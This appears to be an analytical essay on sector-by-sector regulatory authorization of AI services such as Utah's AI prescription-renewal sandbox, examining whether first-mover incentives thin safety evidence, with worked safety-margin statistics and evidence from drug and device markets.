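# First-mover incentives in sector-by-sector AI authorization and their effect on safety margins

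## How AI services are authorized one profession at a time

Under sector-by-sector authorization, a government permits AI services in regulated work one profession or task at a time, either through the body that already regulates the profession or with that body's agreement. The officials who can allow an AI service to renew prescriptions have no authority over one that drafts court claims or drives a taxi. Several US states and the UK have moved in this direction since 2024. As a side effect, each profession, and often each task within it, has its own first approval for a firm to win. This raises the question of whether firms race for those first approvals and, if so, whether they bring regulators weaker evidence that their services are safe.

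### Why a machine needs a change in the rules

Software cannot hold the licenses that doctors, lawyers and commercial drivers need, because professional law grants permission to people. A medical board licenses a person who has a degree and has passed exams, and that person can lose the license for bad work. A prescription is valid when a person with the right license issues it, and practicing medicine without a license is a crime in US states. Lawyers work under a similar rule, but its scope varies by place. American states generally bar unlicensed people from advising someone on a particular case, while England and Wales reserve only a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorized people and firms. Someone who drives passengers for money needs a driver's license and usually a further permit.

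A doctor or solicitor may still use AI. If a licensed person reviews the output and signs it, that person has legally done the work and is responsible for it. Firms that want to drop the signature face a legal problem, but they have a strong financial incentive to do so because the reviewer's time is often the main expense. In a UK government press release, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* (2025), Rafie Faruq, chief executive of the legal AI company Genie, said that AI-generated legal advice "may constitute unauthorised practice of law".

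### The legal routes

Most of the new AI programs rely on a waiver inside a regulatory sandbox. In these supervised, time-limited programs, a firm offers a service while the authorities waive or adapt certain rules. The UK government's guidance *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes these programs from advisory sandboxes, where officials explain the existing rules and waive nothing. Both kinds are called sandboxes, so the name alone doesn't show whether any rules are waived. In the US, the law firm Manatt points out in *Testing the Future of AI* that some state "sandboxes" are regulatory relief programs that run tests in the real world rather than in a controlled environment.

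In Utah, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs an agreement with the firm and the agency whose rules the state will relax. The relief lasts up to two years, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of such programs by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. It can be an exemption, a cap on fines, or a "cure period" in which the firm may fix a violation before any penalty. In Texas, the Department of Information Resources and any agency whose rules are affected decide whether to approve a firm, which may then test its system for up to 36 months without the license it would otherwise need. A Texas applicant must describe the system and its use, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, plan how to reduce risks, and show that it complies with federal AI law. These requirements, as Manatt lists them, don't specify how much testing is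 enough.

When the waiver expires, the firm falls back under the ordinary rules unless those rules have changed. Under the UK plan described in *Regulatory sandboxes*, the government identifies a legal barrier, legislates for a sandbox, takes applications, agrees the scope and safeguards with each firm, monitors the test, and then decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law. A successful service can then spread across the country. A waiver therefore gives a firm time and some influence over the permanent rule. In Utah, the office's first half-year of work focused on mental health and led to a state law on mental health chatbots.

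Licensing a firm involves no waiver of rules. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority can authorize a business as a law firm, and that business may then sell legal work done largely by software. The firm must still meet the ordinary duties, including having insurance and named people who are responsible for compliance. The authorization has no set end date, though the regulator can attach conditions or withdraw it. The only new element is the regulator's judgment that a firm built around software can meet rules designed for firms full of lawyers.

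Permits for driverless cars cover the vehicles and the company that runs them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may test with a safety driver, test without one, and deploy its cars to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Lawmakers have already replaced the requirement for a human driver with conditions on the car and the operator, so a company needs no individual exemption from the state's licensing rule. A testing permit runs for a fixed term, while a deployment permit lets the company operate commercially, within the approved area and conditions, for as long as the department keeps it in force.

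Product clearance is the oldest of these routes. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If there is no such device, the maker files a De Novo request. Once the FDA grants it, later makers can compare their own devices to the new one. Clearance normally waives no rules and has no expiry date. It lets the maker sell the product nationwide for the stated use, but state law still determines who may prescribe.

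In December 2025, the FDA announced its own waiver, a pilot called TEMPO. It lets up to 40 manufacturers, ten for each clinical use, offer digital health devices without premarket authorization to patients in a federal payment program, for as long as that program covers the care. A firm that waits to apply may find no places left.

One service can need several of these permissions at once, and a waiver covers only the laws of the government that grants it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a waiver of Utah's rules does not protect a firm from liability under California or federal law.

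### One rulebook or many

One alternative is a single law for all AI, and the main example is the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, describes it as laying down "horizontal rules", meaning rules that cut across sectors. Duties depend on how risky a use is, and they bind every provider in a category from the same day, so providers have no first approval to compete for. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the start date is now 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

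British politicians have argued over the same choice. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026 (Hansard, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026), Lord Holmes of Richmond welcomed the government's sandbox plan but objected to proceeding "Bill by Bill". He argued that a cross-sector AI bill would better serve clarity, consistency and coherence. A fair reply is that different domains demand different metrics, thresholds and test methods, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) points out. A bad prescription and a missed court deadline hurt people in different ways, and the medical board and the court each know the failures in their own field best.

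Horizontal rules such as the AI Act apply in addition to professional licensing. A company that meets every duty in the Act still cannot prescribe in a country whose law reserves prescribing to doctors. Such rules may make the evidence more uniform, but as long as licensing remains, someone will still have to be the first to get an exception.

Utah illustrates how many first approvals one profession can offer. According to Manatt, the state chose prescription renewals as its initial medical test case because refills burden doctors with paperwork and carry low clinical risk. It has also shown interest in diagnostic support, new prescriptions, mental health support and specialty care, which makes five possible first approvals. If ten states did the same, each with its own waiver, there would be fifty in medicine, and fields such as law and transport could add more.

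When a regulator reviews the pioneer, the first firm to seek approval for a kind of AI service, she has no earlier applications to compare it with. By the tenth application, she knows roughly how much testing a serious firm does, which failures appeared after launch, and which promises firms kept. With the pioneer, she has to decide how much safety evidence to demand (tests, reviewed cases, trials and incident records that show how often the service causes harm) when the only example of such evidence was written by the applicant. There may also be no agreed test she can use. Buscemi and colleagues found that AI tests lack standardization and that official technical guidelines for the EU's sandboxes did not yet exist.

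A regulator reviewing the first application in a profession can borrow standards from a neighboring task or from another state that went first. She can also compare the machine with human professionals, where someone has measured their error rates, and require the first applicant to start small. But whatever she settles on is likely to become the reference point for firms that later seek the same kind of approval. The FDA's De Novo procedure makes this a formal rule, while in a regulatory sandbox it happens by habit, if at all.

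### Where the programs stand in late 2026

Utah has the longest-running AI program among the US states, dating from a 2024 law. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reported that the state was still letting companies test under customized oversight in September 2026. By early 2026, Utah had signed three relief agreements in health care, including one for prescription renewals. Texas has also written its program into law. Delaware is often listed with these states, but in January 2026 a subcommittee there was still drafting legislation for an AI agent sandbox. Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Ohio considered sandbox bills in 2025 but did not pass them.

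Nothing comparable exists for US federal law as a whole. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI developers request waivers from federal regulations, including FDA approval requirements. The bill made no progress in 2025, but the Center for American Progress still criticized it in September 2026, calling it an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* (2026).

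The UK, whose financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, has moved partway toward authorizing AI services one profession at a time. In October 2025 the government announced its AI Growth Lab, with healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing as the initial sectors. *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, by the law firm RPC, explains that the government asked whether it should run one central lab or regulators should run their own for each sector. According to the press release, the lab could not relax consumer protection and safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property rules. It is unclear whether it could relax a rule that only a licensed human may do a job, since such rules usually exist to protect the public.

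The Growth Lab needs an act of Parliament before it can waive anything in primary legislation. A minister told the UK Parliament in 2026 that the government intended to introduce a Regulating for Growth Bill, and in July the government still said it would seek the sandbox powers. In September, HM Treasury promoted powers to help firms test and scale technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (*Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). A month later, it announced scoping work on another sandbox, for AI agents in cyber security (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

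Britain is running the advisory version of its AI Growth Lab. It began with legal services in June 2026 and involves four regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* gives a closing date of 27 September. The launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), states that taking part is not approval or endorsement and that all legal requirements remain unchanged. A firm that is accepted gets advice and perhaps some credibility. It may also have a say in the rules, because the regulators will consider after the tests whether any should change, according to Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab*.

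The EU's AI Act originally required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since late July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, mainly for systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. The delay reflects how little was ready. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox and five other countries were building one. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that December the Spanish authority published guidelines drawing on the experience.

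These European sandboxes serve a different purpose from Utah's. They help companies prepare for the AI Act but don't grant a license to practice a profession. Participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any damage they cause to others during testing, as The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains. They also receive an exit report that can support their case in a later audit. A place in an EU sandbox is therefore less valuable to a company than an American waiver, and if companies race for first approval anywhere, they are more likely to do so in the US states.

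Other countries use the name for different arrangements. The United Arab Emirates has issued temporary licenses for new technologies since 2019, while Singapore offers firms grants and access to AI systems instead of regulatory relief, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### The argument in four premises

Firms and their backers say openly that they want speed. In the UK press release, Luther Lowe of the startup investor Y Combinator said that for its companies "faster time to market matters", and the Future of Privacy Forum lists the chance to be seen as forerunners among the benefits of a sandbox. Wanting speed does not by itself mean cutting corners on safety. Linking the two requires several further claims, the last of which concerns the safety margin, defined as the highest acceptable harm rate minus the highest harm rate that the evidence leaves plausible. Thin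 evidence leaves higher harm rates plausible, so the margin can shrink even when the service is no more dangerous than before.

The argument needs all of its premises. If being first brings no advantage, firms have no reason to race, and a regulator who sends back weak applications can stop the process however hard firms compete. Each premise may also hold in one profession and fail in another.

1. **Being first pays.** The pioneer gains a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from entering earlier than an equally good rival.
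2. **The reward makes firms hurry.** They apply or launch sooner than they would if no rival could get there before them.
3. **Hurry thins the evidence.** The time comes out of testing, and not out of paperwork, marketing or idle waiting.
4. **Regulators let the thinner evidence through.** They approve the service on what the firm brings, without demanding more or limiting the service enough to make up for the gap.

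**Conclusion:** sector-by-sector authorization, by creating many first approvals to win, shrinks safety margins.

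## What safety evidence shows and how a safety margin is measured

Anyone who says that races shrink safety margins needs a way to calculate them. The margin is the highest rate of harm the regulator would accept minus the highest rate the tests have not ruled out. If the regulator would accept harm in 2 percent of cases and the tests only rule out rates above 3 percent, the margin is −1 percentage point, and the firm has not shown that its service is safe.

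Insurance policies and monitoring plans may be worth having, but they are not safety evidence because they do not give the regulator a harm rate. The evidence requirement is the safety evidence the regulator demands before granting or widening an approval.

Some requirements are vague. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, but gives no figure. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials told the state's medical board that the company must show "consistent safety" before doctors stop checking each renewal in advance. The department does give figures for Legion, a firm with a later agreement. Physicians must agree with Legion's AI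 on more than 98 percent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

### Thin evidence and dangerous services

A safe service can have a negative margin if it has been tested on too few cases. For example, suppose an AI service harms one patient in 1,000, and its maker has tested it on 100 cases and seen no harm. A rival service harms 15 patients in 1,000, and its maker has tested it on 5,000 cases and found 75 harms. If the limit is 2 percent, the safer service has a margin of about −1 point, because 100 cases are too few to rule out a harm rate near 3 percent. The more harmful service has a margin of about +0.2 points. A regulator who approved the safer service would probably have made a good decision, but without enough evidence to justify it.

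A race to market can therefore do damage even if hurried firms build products as good as anyone else's, because testing no longer reliably catches the bad ones. Suppose a service harms 3 patients in 100, which is over the limit. Its chance of getting through testing without a single harm is 47 percent with 25 test cases, about 5 percent with 100, and about one in 2,000 with 250. If hurried firms submit 25 cases where patient ones would have submitted 250, most of the approved services may still be within the limit, but the regulator can no longer reliably stop the others.

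### The arithmetic when nobody sees any harm

If a service causes harm at rate p, and each case is independent of the rest, the chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a rate is implausible if it would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible, the 95 percent upper bound:

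upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This approximation is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder of how much risk can remain when the observed complication rate is zero.

| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound | 3/n | Margin if 2% is acceptable |
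|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.29% | 12% | −9.29 points |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | −0.95 points |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% | +0.81 points |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | +1.40 points |

The 2 percent limit is hypothetical, and the number of cases needed depends heavily on it. The margin turns positive at 149 clean cases with that limit, but a limit of 0.1 percent would require 2,995. Each extra case also adds less to the margin than the one before. Going from 100 to 250 cases adds 1.76 percentage points, while going from 250 to 500 adds only 0.59. How much a hurried firm reduces its margin by stopping early therefore depends on how many cases it would otherwise have tested.

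Kalra and Paddock used the same formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did kill people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Robotaxi firms have since driven far more, so the calculation is now mainly of historical interest, but the same problem arises with any rare harm.

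Prescribing has the same problem. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians check the AI's decisions for 1,250 patients before moving to checking only samples. Even if none of those patients were harmed, a harm rate as high as about one in 420 would still be plausible. An error that kills one patient in 10,000 would have an 88 percent chance of not appearing among them, and ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 cases without such a death. Even a firm willing to delay its launch is unlikely to run that many first. For such errors, a regulator has to rely on other methods, such as excluding dangerous drugs or paying testers to attack the system.

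The margin also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 100 clean cases give an upper bound of 0.69 percent, and the margin rises from −0.95 to +1.31 percentage points. Two applicants' margins are therefore comparable only if both were calculated at the same confidence level.

Some statisticians object to the bound itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the data with other knowledge of the risk, partly because deliberately cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later. The objection is reasonable, since a regulator who knows that pharmacists safely extend the same prescriptions has grounds to expect a low harm rate. But much of what she knows about a pioneer's service comes from the company seeking her approval.

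### What pooling hides

A bound calculated from 250 cases applies to the whole mix of cases. If those cases are spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group has 25, and the bound within each group is about 11 percent. Suppose the AI harms 8 percent of patients in one group and nobody in the other nine. The overall rate is 0.8 percent, which is under the 2 percent limit, and reviewers have a one-in-eight chance of seeing no harm in the group with the 8 percent rate.

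Doctronic's agreement covers 192 drugs in nine classes, but only five are anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs, which prevent clots and can cause serious bleeding. If requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 would involve these drugs, so few that a harm rate of more than a third would remain plausible for the class. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals "in each drug class", which would have been far better evidence, but the agreement sets 250 patients as the total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) later proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding separate checks for three of the five clotting drugs.

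Repeat customers also weaken the count. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's history, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong, so three renewals for one person are weaker evidence than three for different people.

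Splitting the cases can go too far. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. It is very unlikely that all ten drug groups have harm rates of 11 percent at once, and a system that handles one blood-pressure drug well will probably handle a similar one. Grouping drugs by how badly an error would hurt the patient makes more sense than demanding hundreds of cases for every drug.

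### Why agreement is not the same as safety

The arithmetic so far assumes a count of harms, but AI prescribing firms mostly count how often the AI and a clinician agree. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a study by Doctronic's own research group, compared the two in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Their treatment plans were compatible in 496 visits, a disagreement rate of 0.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.2 to 1.9 percent). Doctronic cited the study in its proposal to Utah.

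The true harm rate could be above or below the 0.8 percent disagreement rate. It could be higher because the AI and the clinician can agree on a plan that hurts the patient, and any such cases would be among the 496 where they agreed. It could be lower because the AI may be right when they disagree. Hayat and colleagues found no immediate or serious risk in Doctronic's four divergent cases. They also cite a study of another system that agreed with clinicians in only 56.8 percent of 461 visits, yet experts rated its recommendations optimal more often than the clinicians' (77.1 percent against 67.1).

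The clinicians in the Doctronic study had also received the AI's notes before they met the patient. An OpenAI language model judged whether their plans were compatible with the AI's, and a physician reviewed only the visits where the main diagnoses appeared to differ. A clinician who reads a confident, well-organized note may adopt its mistakes, and neither check would reveal that.

Deference by reviewers reduces the safety margin. 250 cases without an objection show that the rate of *noticed* harm is below 1.19 percent. If reviewers notice only half of the AI's harmful recommendations, the true rate could be as high as 2.38 percent, and with a 2 percent limit, the margin falls from +0.81 points to −0.38. One way to measure deference is to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

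The agreement rate in the Utah results depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommended renewals over the first five months. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases. Because the second physician saw only cases where the first hadn't agreed, the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the agreed cases to a second physician.

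A numerical threshold such as Legion's doesn't remove these problems, and it is also subject to sampling error. A firm that needs more than 98 percent agreement over 250 requests can pass with four disagreements, even though its true disagreement rate could be about 3.6 percent.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the number. The most common conditions in Doctronic's 500 visits were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Its Utah service, however, renews long-term medication, where the danger may be a slow decline in kidney function that the patient hasn't noticed. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated cases and tidy case histories, and that good results on them don't establish safety in real care. The Utah memorandum acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among the people who choose the service,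 so even a good safety record with these real patients may not hold for later users.

### Updates after the test

These calculations apply only if patients will use the same system that was tested. In its proposal, Doctronic promises continuous improvement, including regular updates to the system's safety parameters. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, since reviewers had found some of its refusals too cautious. That may well help patients, but the system would then approve requests it used to refuse, and the earlier cases provide little evidence about those.

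If a firm changes its model after 200 of 250 cases, only the last 50 strictly apply to the new version, and the upper bound rises from 1.19 percent to 5.8 percent. Treating every small fix as a new product would be excessive, so the firm could rerun the stored cases on each new version and collect fresh ones for the decisions that changed, provided it hadn't used the stored cases to tune the model. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from the health policy scholar Michelle Mello that vendors may be able to make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it received at first.

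### What to compare between pioneers and later applicants

If racing thins the evidence, pioneers should bring less of it than they would have brought without rivals. Nobody can observe that directly. The nearest substitute is to compare pioneers with follow-on applicants, the firms that seek the same kind of approval later, on measures that a regulator could record for both:

- The number of cases tested on the current version, with separate counts for each group of drugs or tasks where errors have different consequences. On the headline count, Doctronic and Legion are level, since both have a first stage of 250 and a second of 1,000.
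- The independence of the tester. Doctronic's own physicians produced the five-month results. In March 2026 there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but the state has since started one.
- How the tester scores severity. Doctronic sorted its disagreements with a published risk scale, and the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Without a shared scale, one firm's ten disagreements could be milder than another's two.
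- The human baseline, meaning how often professionals make the same errors. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* say that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other, which is more informative than a bare percentage. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) went further and put physicians in a separate arm of the study. They scored 90 percent on management plans and the AI 82 percent, but with 30 visits per arm the confidence intervals overlapped.
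- The length of follow-up. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. A case that looks clean on the day of the renewal may not look clean a year later.

A follow-on applicant may have good reason to submit fewer cases than the pioneer did, because the regulator has already learned something about the task from the pioneer's record. Even if both submit the same number, the pioneer may have submitted too few. Any comparison must also specify when the evidence is counted. Under staged authorization, approval begins with full human review and loosens as the firm meets set benchmarks, so a pioneer can start with almost no evidence while doctors still check every decision. The margin matters most when doctors stop checking decisions in advance.

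## What the first approved firm gains and what it pays

Any firm benefits from approval, so the advantage of being first is only what a firm earns beyond what it would have earned as the second. Part of that advantage comes from the market. Customers who try the first service may stay with it, and their use gives the firm data and a reputation. These gains would exist even if nobody needed permission to sell. Authorization can add others, such as a period as the only legal seller, influence over the standard that rivals must meet, and the publicity of being "first approved". A regulator can reduce the gains from authorization by changing its terms, but has much less control over whether customers stay.

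Most of the good measurements come from medicine, where products need approval one by one and data companies track the sales of each.

### How much of the market the first seller keeps

Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, studied US drug sales from 1997 to 2011. The first drugs in a market held a share about 23 percentage points higher than later entrants over their first five years. One reason is that doctors are reluctant to prescribe unfamiliar drugs, and the first drug has time to become familiar. But drugs that arrived within two years of the first did not do significantly worse, and after two years the disadvantage grew with the delay. The 23-point average therefore overstates what a firm loses if a rival beats it by a few months.

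The first drug on the market might also sell better because it is a better drug. Medlyn reports in *Why launching a new drug first is key* that Stephane Regnier and David Ridley tried to rule this out by comparing only drugs of similar quality. The 50 drugs in their study entered the market between 1998 and 2009, and neither US nor French regulators considered them an important improvement on what was available. A drug that arrived two years after the first, with the same spending on promotion, had an expected peak market share of about 34 percent. Ridley attributes this to patients with chronic diseases, who take the same drug for years and won't switch to one that is "basically the same".

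Copies of older drugs help separate the market gains of being first from the legal ones. The first generic often captures 80 percent more of the market than the second, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *How Timing Shapes Biosimilar Success*. But US law can give the first generic a period of exclusivity, so its lead combines customers' habits with legal protection. Most biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made from living cells, get no comparable period, as Kozlowski, Flowers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Uptake and Competition Among Biosimilar Biological Products*. Any lead the first of these biosimilars has should therefore come mostly from the market.

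McGeeney, Sertkaya and colleagues, in *Measuring the First Mover Advantage in US Biosimilar Markets*, found such a lead in four of the six markets they analyzed. They fitted growth and decay curves to monthly sales from 2015 to 2023 to project where each product's share would settle. In those four markets, the first biosimilar was projected to end 8.9 to 12.0 percentage points ahead of the second. At roughly $5 million in annual sales per point, that lead is worth about $45 million to $60 million a year. The same team's earlier conference abstract, *Value of Being the First Biosimilar Entrant*, described the existing evidence as mixed. Several companies launched biosimilars before settling all their patent disputes, and McGeeney and colleagues think the long-term advantage could partly explain why. If so, the firms accepted more legal risk to be early, though that doesn't mean they did less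 testing.

In Europe, the first biosimilars of one group of anti-inflammatory drugs kept more than 70 percent of some biosimilar markets, according to research cited in *Biosimilar competition in European markets of TNF-alpha inhibitors*. Their makers also cut prices less until the next competitors arrived.

The first firm's lead seems to depend heavily on who chooses the product. *Biosimilar underutilization alone does not foretell a broken biologics market* followed four original drugs in the US after biosimilars arrived. Remicade's market share had fallen by 45 percent by the sixth year, but it was still the most widely used version. Herceptin and Neupogen lost much more market share, and insurers had become less likely to prefer them over their biosimilars. An AI service might keep its patients for years if they chose it themselves, but it could lose them all at the end of a contract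 if an insurer chose it.

Drug studies can't measure the value of usage data, because a pill doesn't improve as more people take it. An AI firm can learn from each case a professional corrects and show the regulator a growing record of reviewed cases. That could make the pioneer's lead larger than in medicine. But rivals that build on the same general-purpose model get its improvements without having customers of their own.

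### What the authorization adds

The clearest gain a government can create is a legal monopoly. *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that in US drug law a regulatory exclusivity is a period in which the FDA protects an approved drug from competing applications, whereas a patent gives its owner rights over an invention in exchange for disclosing it. Exclusivities range from 180 days for certain generic firms that challenge a patent to 12 years for biologic drugs, according to the Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress*.

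Zhang and Zhao, of the Toulouse School of Economics, estimate that the 180-day exclusivity reward raises the rate at which generic firms challenge patents by about 4 percentage points. They estimate that a two-year period would bring the rate to 15.38 percent, mainly because firms would enter markets that nobody now contests. This shows that a reward for being first can attract firms that would not otherwise have applied, but it provides little evidence about whether firms that would have applied anyway hurry more.

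The first approved firm can also have the market to itself without legal exclusivity, because each rival needs its own approval. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined high-risk medical devices in the US and found that the first device of its kind was alone on the market for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices.

An AI pioneer may earn less from such a period because, while professionals still check every case, it doesn't get the labor savings that made the waiver attractive. If a rival arrives just as the checks loosen, the pioneer will have had the market to itself only while its costs were high. Utah also didn't reserve AI prescribing for Doctronic, since it later signed an agreement with Legion.

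Influence over the standard could be worth more, although none of these medical studies measures its value. If the first firm persuades a regulator to measure safety by how often an AI agrees with doctors, the standard would favor an AI that imitates doctors well. A rival's AI that often disagreed with doctors, and was often right when it did, would have trouble passing even if it harmed fewer patients.

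Publicity is harder to assess because every approved firm gets some of it. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff ask whether approval affects consumers' initial confidence in a product. If it does, the second and third firms would benefit too. Only the headlines about the first approval are exclusive to the first firm. Investors' response to firms in fintech sandboxes is probably the closest measure of what that attention is worth.

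### Why a regulator may favor the first product

The first applicant may also get a quicker decision, a pattern that Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) call early entrant protection in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*. One possible cause is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it regulates. Another is pressure from consumers, which can favor early firms even if the agency has no interest in helping them.

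Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, set out the mathematics behind the consumer explanation. In his model, an agency has to decide when to stop reviewing a drug and approve it. It doesn't know how dangerous the drug is, but it learns from trial results as they come in. If s is the agency's uncertainty at the start (a variance), σ² is the amount of random noise in the trials, and t is the time spent on review, then:

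remaining uncertainty = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Uncertainty falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the agency learns less from each extra month of waiting. It still has good reason to wait, because approving a dangerous drug would damage its reputation, and a recall would not repair the damage. It approves the drug once the estimated danger falls below a threshold, which is higher when approval brings a larger political benefit.

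That payoff depends on how many patients still lack a treatment. In simplified form, for the Nth drug for a disease:

payoff = L × ψ × γ_N × (1 − γ_1) × … × (1 − γ_(N−1))

Here L is the number of patients, ψ is the number of people who lobby the agency for each patient, and γ is the fraction of patients a given drug cures. Carpenter's full version also accounts for the firm's political influence and for drugs the agency expects to receive soon. The model assumes that patients who already have an effective drug stop pressing for another.

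Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them. With ψ equal to 1, its payoff is 50,000. A second drug cures 80 percent, but only 50,000 people still need treatment, so its payoff is 40,000 and its expected review is longer. A large enough improvement can reverse this result. If the first drug cures 10 percent and the second 90 percent, the payoffs are 10,000 and 81,000, and the agency has more reason to review the second quickly.

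AIDS drugs are the standard example. Political pressure on the FDA eased considerably after it approved AZT in 1987, according to *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004). The next treatments were arguably superior in many respects, but the FDA did not approve them as quickly until 1992.

To test the theory more widely, Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues analyzed 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. Approval took longer the later a drug entered its market, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months. Characteristics of the disease strongly influenced this pattern while characteristics of the firm did not, which supports the consumer explanation over capture. The 3.6 months is the difference between drugs that are far apart in the queue, however. Stern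 reports from the same research that going from first to second adds little more than a week, so a drug company gains almost nothing from this effect by beating its nearest rival.

For safety, the reason an approval comes sooner matters more than the time saved. In Carpenter's model, the agency learns only by waiting, so a quicker approval rests on less evidence. A state that wants to show it welcomes AI might have a similar reason to approve the first service quickly. The first firm's safety margin could then be thin even if the firm itself was in no hurry.

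### Why the first medical device waits longer

Stern found the opposite pattern in medical devices. She analyzed 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, that firms submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The agency sorts devices by design and function into product codes, and she compared the first device in each code with the first one that applied after the pioneer's approval. The pioneers' reviews took 7.2 months (34 percent) longer, after she controlled for the year, the medical specialty, the firm, its experience with the FDA and any right to a faster review. Second and third devices didn't wait significantly longer than later ones, so the delay was almost entirely limited to the first.

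That delay is long compared with the few years a pioneer has the market to itself. Stern estimates that it costs the firm about 8 percent of a device's lifetime revenue. She assumes that 38 percent of revenue arrives in the first three years, a figure based on one large manufacturer, and that the delay removes a fifth of that early revenue. She also calculates that tying up money during those months costs a firm at least another $6.7 million, on a typical development cost of $94 million.

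Across eight families of heart devices, being first in a new FDA product code added 5.3 to 7.2 months to the review, even after Stern accounted for whether the underlying technology was new. New technology itself had no statistically significant effect, although one would expect reviewers to need more time to understand it. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which treats dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it gave new product codes to some redesigned versions, including one with two electrodes in the heart. The first device in a new code still took longer, even though the agency knew by then how defibrillators worked.

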